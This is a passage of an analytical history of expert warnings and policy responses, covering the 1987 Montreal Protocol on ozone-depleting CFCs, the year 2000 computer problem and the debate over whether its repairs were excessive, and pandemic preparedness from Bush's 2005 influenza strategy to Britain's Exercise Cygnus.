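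The negotiators had better evidence from an assessment that NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had begun in 1984 with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations Environment Programme and several European bodies. About 150 scientists worked for more than a year on the resulting report, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which ran to nearly 1,100 pages. *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* reported that the amount of the two main CFCs in the air had nearly doubled in a decade, and it projected an ozone loss of about 9 percent by the later twenty-first century if emissions continued at the 1980 rate. The Academy had predicted a similar loss in 1976, but Americans had written its reports, and the British had answered with their own. Because Europeans had helped to write the new assessment, they could hardly dismiss it as American science.

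The third development was a lawsuit. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere" if the effects could endanger public health. In November 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued EPA for failing to regulate CFCs. Its main evidence was EPA's own 1980 notice, which the administration had ignored for four years. The group argued that because the agency had called CFCs a threat in that notice, the law required it to regulate them.

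The two sides settled, and in May 1986 a federal judge ordered EPA to propose rules, or explain why none were needed, by May 1987, and to make a final decision that November. He later extended the deadlines to December 1987 and August 1988. The order left the content of the decision to EPA. But State Department lawyers advised in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions* (Colson and Kennedy 1987) that a court would probably overturn a decision to take no action, because EPA had already put on record that continued CFC use carried a large risk.

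### DuPont changes its position

DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In newspaper advertisements in 1975, it promised to stop if reputable evidence showed that they were harming health by depleting the ozone layer. For the next decade its managers maintained that no such evidence existed. The company researched substitutes in the late 1970s but wound down the work once new regulation seemed unlikely.

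In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which CFC producers and users had formed in 1980 to fight regulation, supported an international limit on growth. DuPont followed within days. It also indicated that it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if there were customers for them.

Government papers from the following spring show why there were no substitutes. EPA had put the question to a panel of chemists, engineers and toxicologists from four countries. They blamed the lack of a market for more expensive chemicals, and thought that only worldwide regulation could create one. CFC-12, the usual refrigerant, sold for about 70 cents a pound, and a DuPont representative told the panel that its replacement would cost two to four dollars. No refrigerator maker would pay that voluntarily, although manufacturers of cars and refrigerators said they could accept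 the higher price, since the refrigerant was a small part of the machine's price.

DuPont also had reason to prefer a treaty to an American law. American producers had lost their domestic aerosol market in 1978, while their European competitors kept theirs. With a court deadline approaching, the company could expect some regulation whatever it did, and a treaty would at least bind Britain's ICI, France's Atochem and Germany's Hoechst too. In 1986, though, DuPont supported only a cap on growth and did not think the science justified deep cuts.

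### The cabinet fight of 1987

The State Department, with EPA's support, had set the American negotiating goals in November 1986: a freeze on emissions, then gradual cuts of as much as 95 percent, with regular reviews of the science. Negotiations began in December. By February, officials in other departments had realized what these goals were.

Documents published by the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that obtains declassified records, show how close the opponents came to reversing it. They gathered around Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and had allies in the Commerce Department, the budget office and the White House. Paul Gigot, a young White House fellow on leave from *The Wall Street Journal*, asked in a memo whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down. Attorney General Edwin Meese, who chaired the cabinet's Domestic Policy Council,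 seems to have sympathized with them. The opponents concentrated on the second stage of the cuts. After a freeze and an automatic 20 percent reduction, the State Department and EPA wanted another 30 percent, for a total of 50 percent.

In late May, newspapers reported that Hodel wanted the government to consider promoting hats, sunglasses and sunscreen instead. He complained that they had misrepresented him, but the ridicule hurt his side. In early June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging Reagan to seek deep cuts.

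The Council of Economic Advisers, three economists who advise the president, had been skeptical about regulating CFCs. In May one of them, Thomas Moore, sent the Domestic Policy Council a comparison of costs and benefits. The economists estimated that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer, with benefits about 100 times the costs. The further 30 percent cut would save another 78,700 lives and also appeared worthwhile. They had left out cataracts, nonfatal cancers and all damage to crops and wildlife.

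The first stage would therefore prevent about 93 percent of the avoidable deaths, because most of the danger came from growth in CFC use, which a freeze would stop. The cabinet was arguing about the least valuable part of the proposal. In EPA's draft testimony, a freeze also provided most of the benefit. It would prevent 92 million of the 105 million extra cases of skin cancer projected if use kept growing, while a 50 percent cut would prevent 97 million.

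A ratio of 100 to 1 also changes how much the scientific doubts matter. If $p$ is the chance that the ozone theory is right, the expected benefits are $100p$ times the costs, so they exceed the costs whenever $p$ is above 1 percent. A cabinet secretary who thought the theory had only one chance in ten of being right should still have supported the first stage. So Hodel's allies had to do more than show that the science was uncertain. The exact figures are less certain than this conclusion. The EPA draft put the deaths that a freeze alone would prevent at 1.8 million, nearly twice the economists' figure. Most of those deaths would occur decades later, so the result depends on how one values a life saved in 2050. But these objections would change the conclusion only if they reduced the benefits a hundredfold.

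In early June Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to Meese that reopening the American position would wreck the negotiations, and asked him to take the question to the president without further delay. Meese replied that the whole cabinet should have its say. Reagan met the Domestic Policy Council on June 18 and wrote in his diary that day, "Right now I don't have the answers". Six days later he initialed every option the State Department and EPA both supported and rejected every one the Interior Department wanted. His staff chose not to publicize the decision.

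Nobody knows exactly why Reagan decided as he did. In his book on the treaty, Benedick credits Shultz's private interventions. The National Security Archive thinks the economists' memo must also have played a major part, and notes that the Iran-Contra hearings had weakened conservatives in the administration that June. Others have pointed out that surgeons had twice removed skin cancer from Reagan's nose in 1985. The evidence that the memo influenced Reagan is circumstantial, but there is good evidence that it influenced officials. Benedick saw it dismay Hodel's side and win over people who had stayed out of the dispute, and it probably carried more weight because the economists had begun as skeptics.

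### A treaty before the proof

Delegates in Montreal signed the protocol on September 16, 1987. Richer countries agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20 percent in the early 1990s and by 50 percent at the end of the decade. They also agreed to a later freeze on halons, related chemicals that firefighters used. Poorer countries got ten extra years. Members could not trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

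At that point, Benedick told the Senate, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. At current emissions, the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years. The few measurements of ultraviolet light at the ground showed a decrease. The European Community had resisted throughout, and American negotiators once came across an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem".

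While the delegates were bargaining, scientists were flying a converted U-2 spy plane and a DC-8 laboratory through the Antarctic hole. About two weeks after the signing, they announced high chlorine levels and the deepest seasonal ozone loss so far. The U.S. Senate ratified the treaty unanimously on March 14, 1988. The next day, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than a hundred scientists whom NASA had brought together to recheck all the older data, reported that ozone over the populated northern latitudes had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent between 1969 and 1986. It also concluded that CFCs and halons were responsible for the Antarctic hole.

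DuPont's change of position that month helps show how much proof matters. Three senators had reminded the company of its 1975 promise, and on March 4 its chairman replied that the evidence did not call for a dramatic reduction in CFCs. On March 24, nine days after the panel reported, DuPont announced that it would aim to stop making them.

### Which explanation fits

The size of the predicted harm explains very little of the policy response. The Academy's highest estimate led to no rule, and its lowest came only three years before the treaty. If science influenced policy, it did so through agreement. *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), by the policy historian Edward Parson, gives much of the credit to the international assessment, which convinced participants on several sides that continued growth in CFCs was too dangerous. The dates fit this account well, since industry changed its position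 within a year of the assessment's release.

The ozone hole is harder to judge as a shock that opened a policy window, because negotiators had officially set it aside and several other things happened at the same time. Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that it influenced them anyway by changing how they read the same uncertain models. This seems right to me about public opinion, and probably about the negotiators too. Until 1985 people could assume that the models exaggerated, but after that they knew the models had missed the largest change in ozone ever observed.

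In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that DuPont changed its position to profit from regulation. The prices in the government's papers support this explanation. But European producers had similar opportunities and fought the treaty, and DuPont resisted a phase-out until the Trends Panel reported. DuPont's interest in a treaty also depended on its expecting to be regulated anyway, so profit better explains why DuPont, the strongest domestic opponent, stopped fighting regulation than where the pressure for regulation came from.

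Some of that pressure came from the lawsuit, which gave the administration a deadline and ruled out the option Hodel's allies would have liked best. According to the National Security Archive, State Department officials warned that without a treaty the courts would force EPA to cut American production unilaterally. Even an official who did not believe in the ozone problem could see that this was worse for American industry than a treaty. But the lawsuit does not explain why Reagan chose 50 percent rather than 20, or why European governments signed without any such deadline. West Germany was already moving toward controls for domestic reasons, and the trade restrictions worried exporters.

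Cost mattered as well. In the draft testimony, EPA estimated that a freeze would cost about $200 million up to 2000 and a 30 percent cut about $700 million, but cautioned that these figures might change. Over 15 years, $700 million is less than $50 million a year, well under half of what Ford's swine flu campaign cost in one year. Companies could make most of the reductions by recycling solvents, testing air conditioners with other gases and packing food in paper. In 1980, nobody had a credible estimate of the cost of controlling anything except spray cans. I think the assessment and the lawsuit made some controls likely by 1986, and the ozone hole, the low cost and the economists' memo made them stricter. But these events fell within about two years of each other and no country went through only one of them, so their effects are hard to separate.

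### Reviews inside the treaty

The Montreal Protocol as first written would not have saved the ozone layer. Scientists found in 1988 that holding chlorine steady would make the Antarctic hole permanent. Chlorine had to fall from about three parts per billion to two for the hole to close.

The Montreal Protocol requires its members to review its controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, using reports from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics. A two-thirds majority can speed up cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member without further ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment that each country ratifies.

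Members used both procedures quickly. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, after which China and India joined. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996. The list of controlled chemicals has grown from 8 to more than 90, according to Benedick. The technology panels helped as much as the scientific ones, because their members were often engineers from the affected industries who could report that their own companies had already managed without CFCs. Electronics firms, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to avoid cleaning them.

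Of the cases so far, this one had the best channel for expert warnings. Most commissions write one report and disband, but the treaty's members ordered these warnings in advance, on a schedule, and met every year with the power to act on them. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the panels reported that the atmosphere contains more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' own figures account for. The members asked for further analysis and encouraged each other to share measurements, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. They also agreed on $695 million for the fund over three years, but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that lack them.

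Climate policy started from the same model but has moved much more slowly. In the summer of 1987 Benedick proposed an official international body to assess climate science, and some officials hostile to environmental rules backed him because they expected it to give governments more control over the scientists. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 and have to approve its summaries line by line, but they cannot vote to tighten anyone's emission limits in response to its findings. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth time to agree on when the next reports should appear, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The larger difference is that a small number of companies made CFCs and could sell the replacements, while fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and many of the firms and countries that sell them have nothing comparable to sell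 instead.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

Members have phased out 99.5 percent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Chlorine and bromine from these substances leave the air slowly, so recovery takes decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that their level over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

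The ozone hole varies from year to year with the weather. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over the continent, and still expects recovery later this century. NASA's Paul Newman estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

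When a warning leads to action that prevents the harm, it can look like a false alarm afterward. Modeling helps with this preparedness paradox in the case of ozone, because scientists understand the chemistry well enough to calculate what would have happened without the treaty and can test the same model against observed ozone. In 2009, Newman and colleagues found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065 if production of ozone-depleting chemicals had kept growing by 3 percent a year. EPA estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Both figures depend on growth assumptions that nobody can check, but the ozone losses measured before controls took effect show that the warning was not a false alarm.

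The treaty still exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, on the assumption that only about 0.5 percent escapes. Reimann (2026) puts the typical loss at 3.6 percent of production, and production is rising. If nothing changes, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about 7 years (range 6 to 11). The executive summary of the next four-yearly assessment is already out, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the full report for release at the end of the year.

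## The year 2000 computer problem

In the 1990s, computer specialists warned governments that many of their machines would fail at the start of the year 2000. Memory had been expensive in the 1960s and 1970s, so programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits, such as 66 for 1966. Programs calculate elapsed time by subtracting one year from another. For a bulldozer last serviced in 1998, the answer in 2000 should be 2000 − 1998 = 2 years, but with two digits it becomes 00 − 98 = −98. The White House's *Press Briefing by John Koskinen* (1998) reports that when officials in the state of Washington turned the clocks forward on large construction machines, the machines would not start because the software registered 98 years without maintenance.

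Programmers could easily correct a single date by expanding the year to four digits or, where memory was short, by having the program read 00 to 50 as years in the 2000s and 51 to 99 as years in the 1900s. Finding every date was much harder, since a large organization might have millions of lines of code, some of it undocumented and in old languages. Its staff then had to test each repaired program together with all the others that exchanged data with it. Many machines also contained embedded chips, and nobody knew how many of those chips used dates.

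### From programmers to the president

Robert Bemer, an American programmer who had helped design the standard code for representing text in computers, published warnings about two-digit years in 1971 and 1979. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) reports that computer science students at Cambridge University heard about the fault from the mid-1970s. Ross Anderson, a computer security specialist there, first encountered it in 1986, at a bank that was replacing its mainframe software. His boss pointed out that the new package used two-digit dates and would start to fail in 1999, on 180-day deposits maturing in 2000. The managers replied that the board had approved the plan and that they would tolerate no opposition. The boss resigned in February 1987, and the bank eventually spent a great deal of money on repairs.

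Organizations that had to make calculations far into the future found the fault early and needed no persuading to fix it. The Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions, discovered it in 1989 and began repairs. Martyn Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's work on the problem, recalled in Gulf Times that the New York Stock Exchange had finished a seven-year, $30 million project by 1995. Most other organizations had hardly started by then.

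The clearest commissioned warning came from the Congressional Research Service, which Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York asked early in 1996 to assess the problem. In Moynihan's view, its July report confirmed "the doomsayers' worst fears". He immediately wrote to President Bill Clinton, proposing that a presidential aide, perhaps a general, make sure all federal agencies and contractors repaired their systems by January 1, 1999. "No word back yet", he told the Senate on September 25, according to the Congressional Record (1996). That day he introduced a bill for a 15-member commission that would report by the end of 1997, but Congress did not create it.

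In 1995 the White House's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set up a committee of agencies, led by the Social Security Administration, to work on the problem. But OMB left each agency to manage its own repairs, and early in 1997 it put the total cost at $2.3 billion, according to *The Year 2000 Computer Problem* (Nunno, 1999). Members of Congress thought the agencies were moving too slowly. Representative Stephen Horn, a California Republican, held the first hearing in April 1996 and began giving agencies school-style grades that July. In February 1997 Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office added the problem to their list of high-risk federal activities. By July OMB's estimate had risen to $2.8 billion. Washington Technology (1997) reported that Horn and his colleagues doubted the figure and cited a new study by the auditors, titled "Time Is Running Out".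 They asked Clinton to explain the problem to the public and appoint a coordinator. Senator Robert Bennett of Utah repeated the request for a coordinator, or "czar", in November.

Clinton agreed on February 4, 1998, 19 months after Moynihan's letter. *Executive Order 13073* (Clinton, 1998) set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, with a representative from every department. He ordered agency heads to give the repairs the highest priority and to send the council someone with the authority to commit their resources. The chairman and the head of OMB had to report to him at least quarterly. He appointed John Koskinen, a former deputy director of OMB, as chairman, and Koskinen started work in March.

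Nunno describes the order as a change from decentralized to central management, as members of Congress had recommended. The timing supports the members' claim to have caused the change, because the White House had gone without a coordinator for more than a year while they asked for one. The Congressional Research Service's report had much less effect by itself. It gave one senator material for a letter, but Clinton acted only after another year and a half of hearings, audits and poor grades, as 2000 approached.

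### How the deadline, the owner and the reports worked together

Because the deadline was fixed, anyone could use the agencies' progress to forecast whether they would finish in time. The House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight's *The Year 2000 Problem* (1998) reported that by August 1998 the agencies had prepared half of about 7,300 "mission critical" systems, those they could not do without. At that pace they would have prepared only 66 percent by March 1999, the president's target, which was supposed to leave nine months for testing. Representative Stephen Horn gave the administration an F in June 1998 and a D in September.

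A forecast of trouble was useful only if someone could act on it. Koskinen attended the monthly management meetings of the six agencies that OMB rated as furthest behind and pressed them to postpone other work. Congress delayed parts of a tax reform law so that the Internal Revenue Service could concentrate on fixing its date problems, and the agency that ran Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, put off changes that a budget law required. A computer department could not have made those choices alone. In October 1998 Congress also provided $3.35 billion, classed as emergency money so that it did not have to cut other programs.

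OMB published the agencies' progress every quarter and named those that were behind. The share of critical systems that were ready rose to 79 percent by March 1999 and 99 percent by November, according to *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* (Dorobek, 1999). From 1996 to early 1998, the government knew the deadline and had Horn's grades, but nobody had authority over the whole effort, and repairs went slowly. This is reasonable evidence that putting someone in charge mattered, though the money and the approaching date must also have helped.

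Britain divided responsibility for the problem and moved it several times. The Department of Trade and Industry began with an awareness campaign called Taskforce 2000. After the 1997 election the job went to a junior minister for small business. Anderson complained that the civil servant in charge spent most of his time preparing a cryptography bill. The government next created Action 2000, a state-sponsored company, to advise businesses. In March 1998 Prime Minister Tony Blair set up a committee of ministers and a team in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government. Later that year Margaret Beckett, who managed the government's business in the House of Commons, took over as the responsible minister. Anderson thought she had almost no staff, but she told Parliament that the Cabinet Office team reported to her (Hansard, 1998).

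British departments were supposed to finish testing by April 1999, but in March only 11 percent of government bodies expected to do so, according to *The Millennium Threat* (1999), a report by the government's auditors, the National Audit Office. The Cabinet Office responded by checking progress monthly instead of quarterly. Action 2000 published color ratings for essential services such as gas and hospitals. The best rating was blue, because green might have implied a guarantee. In April 1999, 9 percent of English health service bodies still had a red rating, meaning a severe risk of disruption. Every department was ready by the end of the year. Britain's slow start did no visible harm, perhaps because its officials recovered well or because the job was easier than they had believed.

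A weakness of both the British and American systems was that they measured how much of the work officials had finished, but not whether a particular repair was worth its cost.

### Costs and outcomes

The United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, of which roughly $8.5 billion was federal, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Britain's central government spent £380 million. Worldwide estimates ranged from about $200 billion to $500 billion, but organizations counted costs in different ways, and some included new equipment they would have bought anyway.

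No country suffered a serious disruption on January 1, 2000. The committee collected examples of smaller failures from official and press sources, though it could not verify each one. An American intelligence satellite system failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time. Some Medicare payments, totaling $50 million, arrived a day late. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down, and in Italy, the court computers in Naples and Venice broke down. In one of the worst known errors, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January to May, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for the risk of Down's syndrome.

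Koskinen's council stayed in place through March to watch for trouble with the leap day, February 29, then closed. The Senate committee had already disbanded.

### The case that governments overreacted

The Australian economist John Quiggin wrote skeptical newspaper columns about the problem in 1998 and 1999. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) argues that most of the money was wasted and that officials could have known this before the date arrived. He thinks they should have chosen "fix on failure" for all but a few critical systems, waiting for something to break and then repairing it.

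He points first to countries that did little to prepare. Italy's coordinating body did not meet until February 1999, and Taskforce 2000, by then a business group, advised travelers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Eastern European countries did almost nothing. None of these countries had serious failures, and neither did the many small businesses that had not prepared.

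Quiggin's second argument is about timing. Many systems reached the year 2000 early, because companies and governments began their 2000 fiscal year during 1999. Gartner, a consulting firm that had helped raise the alarm, estimated that 35 percent of failures would happen in 1999, 10 percent on January 1, and 55 percent during the rest of 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999. Quiggin concluded that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

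This is an interim test, and a short calculation shows how strong it was. Let $m$ be the number of critical failures to expect in 1999. If these are 35 percent of the total, the number to expect later is

$$m\times\frac{65}{35}\approx 1.86\,m.$$

Nobody saw a critical failure in 1999, so the best single estimate of $m$, the expected number that year, is zero, and so is the estimate for later failures. But a higher $m$ could also have produced none by luck. If failures happen independently of one another, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-m}$, which drops to 5 percent when $m$ is about 3.0, so 3.0 is the 95 percent upper bound. Gartner's percentages imply 65 later failures for every 35 in 1999, which puts the upper bound for later failures at 3.0 × 65/35, or about 5.6. An official who trusted those percentages could have ruled out dozens of later critical failures, but not a handful.

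The calculation also assumes that people heard about every critical failure in 1999. If they heard about only half, the bound doubles. Gartner's 35 percent is another weak point because it covered failures of every kind. Accounting and payroll systems use fiscal years and could fail early, but power station controls follow the actual date and could fail only on January 1, 2000. The share of critical failures due in 1999 may have been much lower.

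| Share of critical failures due in 1999 | Upper bound for later failures if people heard of all those in 1999 | If they heard of half | If they heard of one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 percent | 5.6 | 11 | 56 |
| 10 percent | 27 | 54 | 270 |

Quiggin's test was therefore good evidence about financial systems but rather poor evidence about power stations. Because it measured systems in 1999, after years of repairs, it could justify stopping further work that summer but could not show that the earlier work had been unnecessary. In July 1998 OMB expected about a quarter of the total federal cost to fall in the fiscal year ending in September 1999, so stopping in the summer of 1999 would have saved only a small part of the money.

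### Anderson's survey of Cambridge

Anderson had better evidence about individual machines. In July 1998 he gave Cambridge staff his estimates of how the date change might affect them:

- a 5 percent chance of serious national disruption, such as power cuts of more than two days;
- a 15 percent chance of lesser disruption, such as the failure of local utilities in some places;
- a 60 percent chance of disruption caused indirectly by business failures abroad;
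- a 20 percent chance of no measurable damage to the economy.

He said the 5 percent was only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the swine flu advisers of 1976 had been unwilling to offer even that. The outcome he had given a 20 percent chance occurred, which does not discredit the forecast, since such outcomes should happen one time in five. His largest error was about the danger from less prepared countries.

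The university then surveyed the systems in its departments, institutes and colleges, which ran everything from hospital laboratories to kitchens. Most systems had no fault, and many of the rest only needed their date reset by hand. Manufacturers supplied software patches for the expensive equipment, including magnetic resonance scanners. Staff had to replace a few items, such as radiation counters, burglar alarms and door-access systems. Some departments tried to use the survey to get new equipment, and one asked for a microwave oven. Anderson concluded that none of the faults found would have seriously harmed the university, even if everyone had ignored them until January. If an electronic door lock had failed, for example, a locksmith could have fitted an ordinary one in half an hour.

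He published these findings on December 11, 1999, before the outcome was known. By then several dates that pessimists had feared, including January 1 and September 9, 1999, had passed quietly. He thought that small businesses that had done nothing had probably acted rationally. He did not extend this to banks and stock exchanges, which depended on large central systems that could take years to change, and he still thought that a big company might collapse. The university had also received patches from manufacturers, which he thought would otherwise have faced lawsuits. His survey therefore shows how little Cambridge gained from its own checking when its suppliers were checking too.

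### The replies

Defenders of the spending answer that the repairs protected countries and companies that had done nothing. Software companies issued the same patches everywhere, according to The Conversation. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which helped governments share information, adds that late starters could work faster. Repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996, but automated tools later reduced this to a few cents. Engineers had also learned which kinds of equipment were safe, so nobody had to test them all again.

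Quiggin replies that if copying others worked so well, Australia should have done it too. This is fair advice for one country but not for all of them, since the tools and test results existed only because some organizations had started early. Banks, stock exchanges and large governments had the most to lose, so it made sense for them to go first.

Another reply is that many failures went unreported. Companies and governments had no reason to publicize faults they had quickly fixed. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, had declared no incidents to the Cooperation Center although news services had reported many. In American surveys before the date change, more than 70 percent of companies admitted to some failure, yet the public had noticed almost none. Underreporting explains why the lists of glitches are short, but it also supports Quiggin's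 argument. If companies could repair most faults before anyone noticed, waiting to fix systems until they failed was a workable plan for most of them.

Countries such as Bulgaria did depend less on computers, as defenders also say, but this is only part of the answer. After the Cooperation Center adjusted spending for the number of automated systems in each country, its index still ranged from $318 for Sweden to $2 for Bulgaria. Italy had plenty of computers. Quiggin adds that countries with older machines should have fared worse, because the oldest software was the most likely to contain two-digit years. Officials in some late-starting countries turned their clocks back or kept extra staff on duty to run equipment by hand. Those measures were cheap and close to what Quiggin had recommended.

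### How far the preparedness paradox can be tested

A rough calculation shows how strong the preparedness paradox is in this case. Suppose someone starts with even odds that the fault was dangerous, and thinks that a country which repaired its systems would still have had a 95 percent chance of a quiet January if the fault was dangerous. A harmless fault would have made a quiet January certain, so seeing one should raise this person's belief that the fault was harmless only from 50 to about 51 percent.

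Countries that made no repairs are more informative. If a dangerous fault would have left them only a 20 percent chance of a quiet January, a quiet January raises the belief that the fault was not dangerous to 83 percent. But patches from abroad may have protected them. If there was a one in two chance of that, a dangerous fault would have left them about a 57 percent chance of a quiet January, and the belief rises only to 63 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why Italy's experience is evidence against the warning without settling the argument.

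The paradox is weaker for individual kinds of system, because engineers could test them before repair by turning the clock forward. A test on a North Sea oil rig stopped a safety system that detected hydrogen sulfide, a deadly gas. In a 1993 test, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America lost its systems completely. At a Chrysler factory, a test caused the security system to lock everyone in. These tests show that some warnings were right, although they do not show how well staff would have coped when the year changed.

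Other businesses missed an available repair, and the fault disrupted their everyday software. Shops that had not installed a free upgrade to one payment program charged some customers twice, and a trucking company in Portland lost access to its accounts. These failures were annoying but could be fixed.

The predictions about embedded chips were wrong. Early in 1999 experts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail, but tests late that year put the rate at 0.001 percent. In 1998 Koskinen had used a 2 percent rate to suggest that 100 million of the 5 billion chips shipped in one year might have the fault. At the lower rate, the number would have been about 50,000.

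The repairs differed greatly in value. Britain's tax authority spent £30 million and estimated that a failure could have cost up to ten times as much. At that upper estimate, the repairs were worth making if the chance of a failure without them exceeded 10 percent, which seems likely for old programs full of dates. It is much harder to justify writing to every supplier about laboratory equipment whose users could have reset the clock. The warning was right about large financial systems and some safety equipment but a false alarm about most chips and small businesses.

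Quiggin attributes the overspending to how people expected to be blamed. A manager who recommended fixing systems only after they failed would have received little credit for the savings and might have been sued if anything broke, while one who recommended checking everything could claim success if nothing happened. He thinks this incentive was strongest in English-speaking countries, where negligence lawsuits are more common. He suggests that governments appoint an official skeptic to argue against any plan that everyone supports, though he doubts that a skeptic would have prevented the excessive spending. Few officials had reason to review the effort afterward. Australia's official account of an effort estimated at A$12 billion was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

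## Pandemic warnings from 2005 to the Covid inquiries

Few officials reviewed the year 2000 repairs, since little had gone wrong. Covid-19, which killed about 22 million people worldwide by one estimate, led to much longer reviews. Britain opened a public inquiry under a former judge, Heather Hallett, whose first findings appeared in *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024). Her inquiry and reporters in Washington uncovered several warnings that governments had ordered shortly before the pandemic and barely used. In 2005, an American president had responded very differently to a similar warning.

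### Bush's influenza strategy of 2005

On November 1, 2005, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion in emergency funding to prepare for an influenza pandemic. In his *Remarks on the National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness and Response* (2005), he cited two diseases. SARS had infected more than 8,000 people since 2002 and killed nearly 800. H5N1, a bird flu, had infected more than 120 people in Southeast Asia since late 2003 and killed more than 60. Most of those infected had handled infected birds, and Bush said there was no evidence that a pandemic was imminent. He called SARS a preview of what a flu pandemic could do, but a coronavirus causes SARS, and his strategy dealt only with influenza.

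Route Fifty's *Bush sets strategy for dealing with flu pandemic* (2005) connected the plan with the government's failures in New Orleans, which Hurricane Katrina had flooded nine weeks earlier. Bush had also spent part of the summer reading *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic. He told Frances Townsend, the adviser who was already pressing agencies to carry out the Robb–Silberman reforms, that the country needed a plan. There was support in Congress too. PBS's *Pandemic Flu Plan Announced* reported that the Senate had adopted a $7.9 billion package the week before.

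About 70 percent of Bush's request was for vaccines and drugs. He wanted $2.8 billion to develop ways of growing vaccine in cell cultures instead of eggs, $1.2 billion to buy enough H5N1 vaccine for 20 million people, and $1 billion for antiviral drugs. The government would store the vaccine until a pandemic began, as Albert Sabin had proposed in 1976. Domestic planning would get $583 million, including $100 million for the states.

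Congress granted $3.8 billion that December and $2.3 billion the following June, together about 86 percent of the request. The December law also protected manufacturers from most lawsuits over pandemic products. The warning therefore reached step 4, law or budget, although the remedy cost about 15 times as much as Ford's vaccination campaign, adjusted for inflation.

One lasting part of the response was the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which Congress created in 2006 to pay companies to develop vaccines and drugs with no ordinary market. BARDA helped pay for a cell-culture vaccine factory in North Carolina, and in 2020 it handled many of the contracts for Covid-19 vaccines.

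The parts that needed new money or attention every year did worse. The government shipped tens of millions of respirator masks from the national stockpile during the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 and never replaced most of them. Federal grants for hospital preparedness fell by nearly half between 2003 and 2020. Bush had a special assistant for biological defense policy, according to Time's *Bush v Bird Flu*. Later administrations closed that White House office, reopened it and, in 2018, merged it into another.

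The 2005 warning was right about the general danger of a pandemic, but H5N1, the virus it focused on, has still not begun to spread easily between people.

### Exercises Cygnus and Alice in Britain

In October 2016, more than 950 people from the British government, the health service, prisons and local emergency groups took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, the virus affected up to half the population and caused between 200,000 and 400,000 deaths. The exercise fits the definition of a commissioned warning used here, although it was not an expert commission, because officials wrote a report on it for ministers about a future harm.

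Public Health England drew up four main conclusions and 22 detailed lessons. It found that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands" of a severe pandemic. Hospitals, care homes and mortuaries could not expand fast enough, and participants relied on their memories of 2009 instead of reading the plans. The agency also questioned whether care homes could cope if hospitals sent patients to them to free up beds. In one month in the spring of 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients into care homes, many without a Covid test.

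At a National Security Council subcommittee meeting in February 2017, Prime Minister Theresa May and colleagues called pandemic influenza the greatest risk the country faced, but nobody mentioned the main finding that the plans were inadequate. They did ask for a program of work, and officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which was supposed to finish early in 2018.

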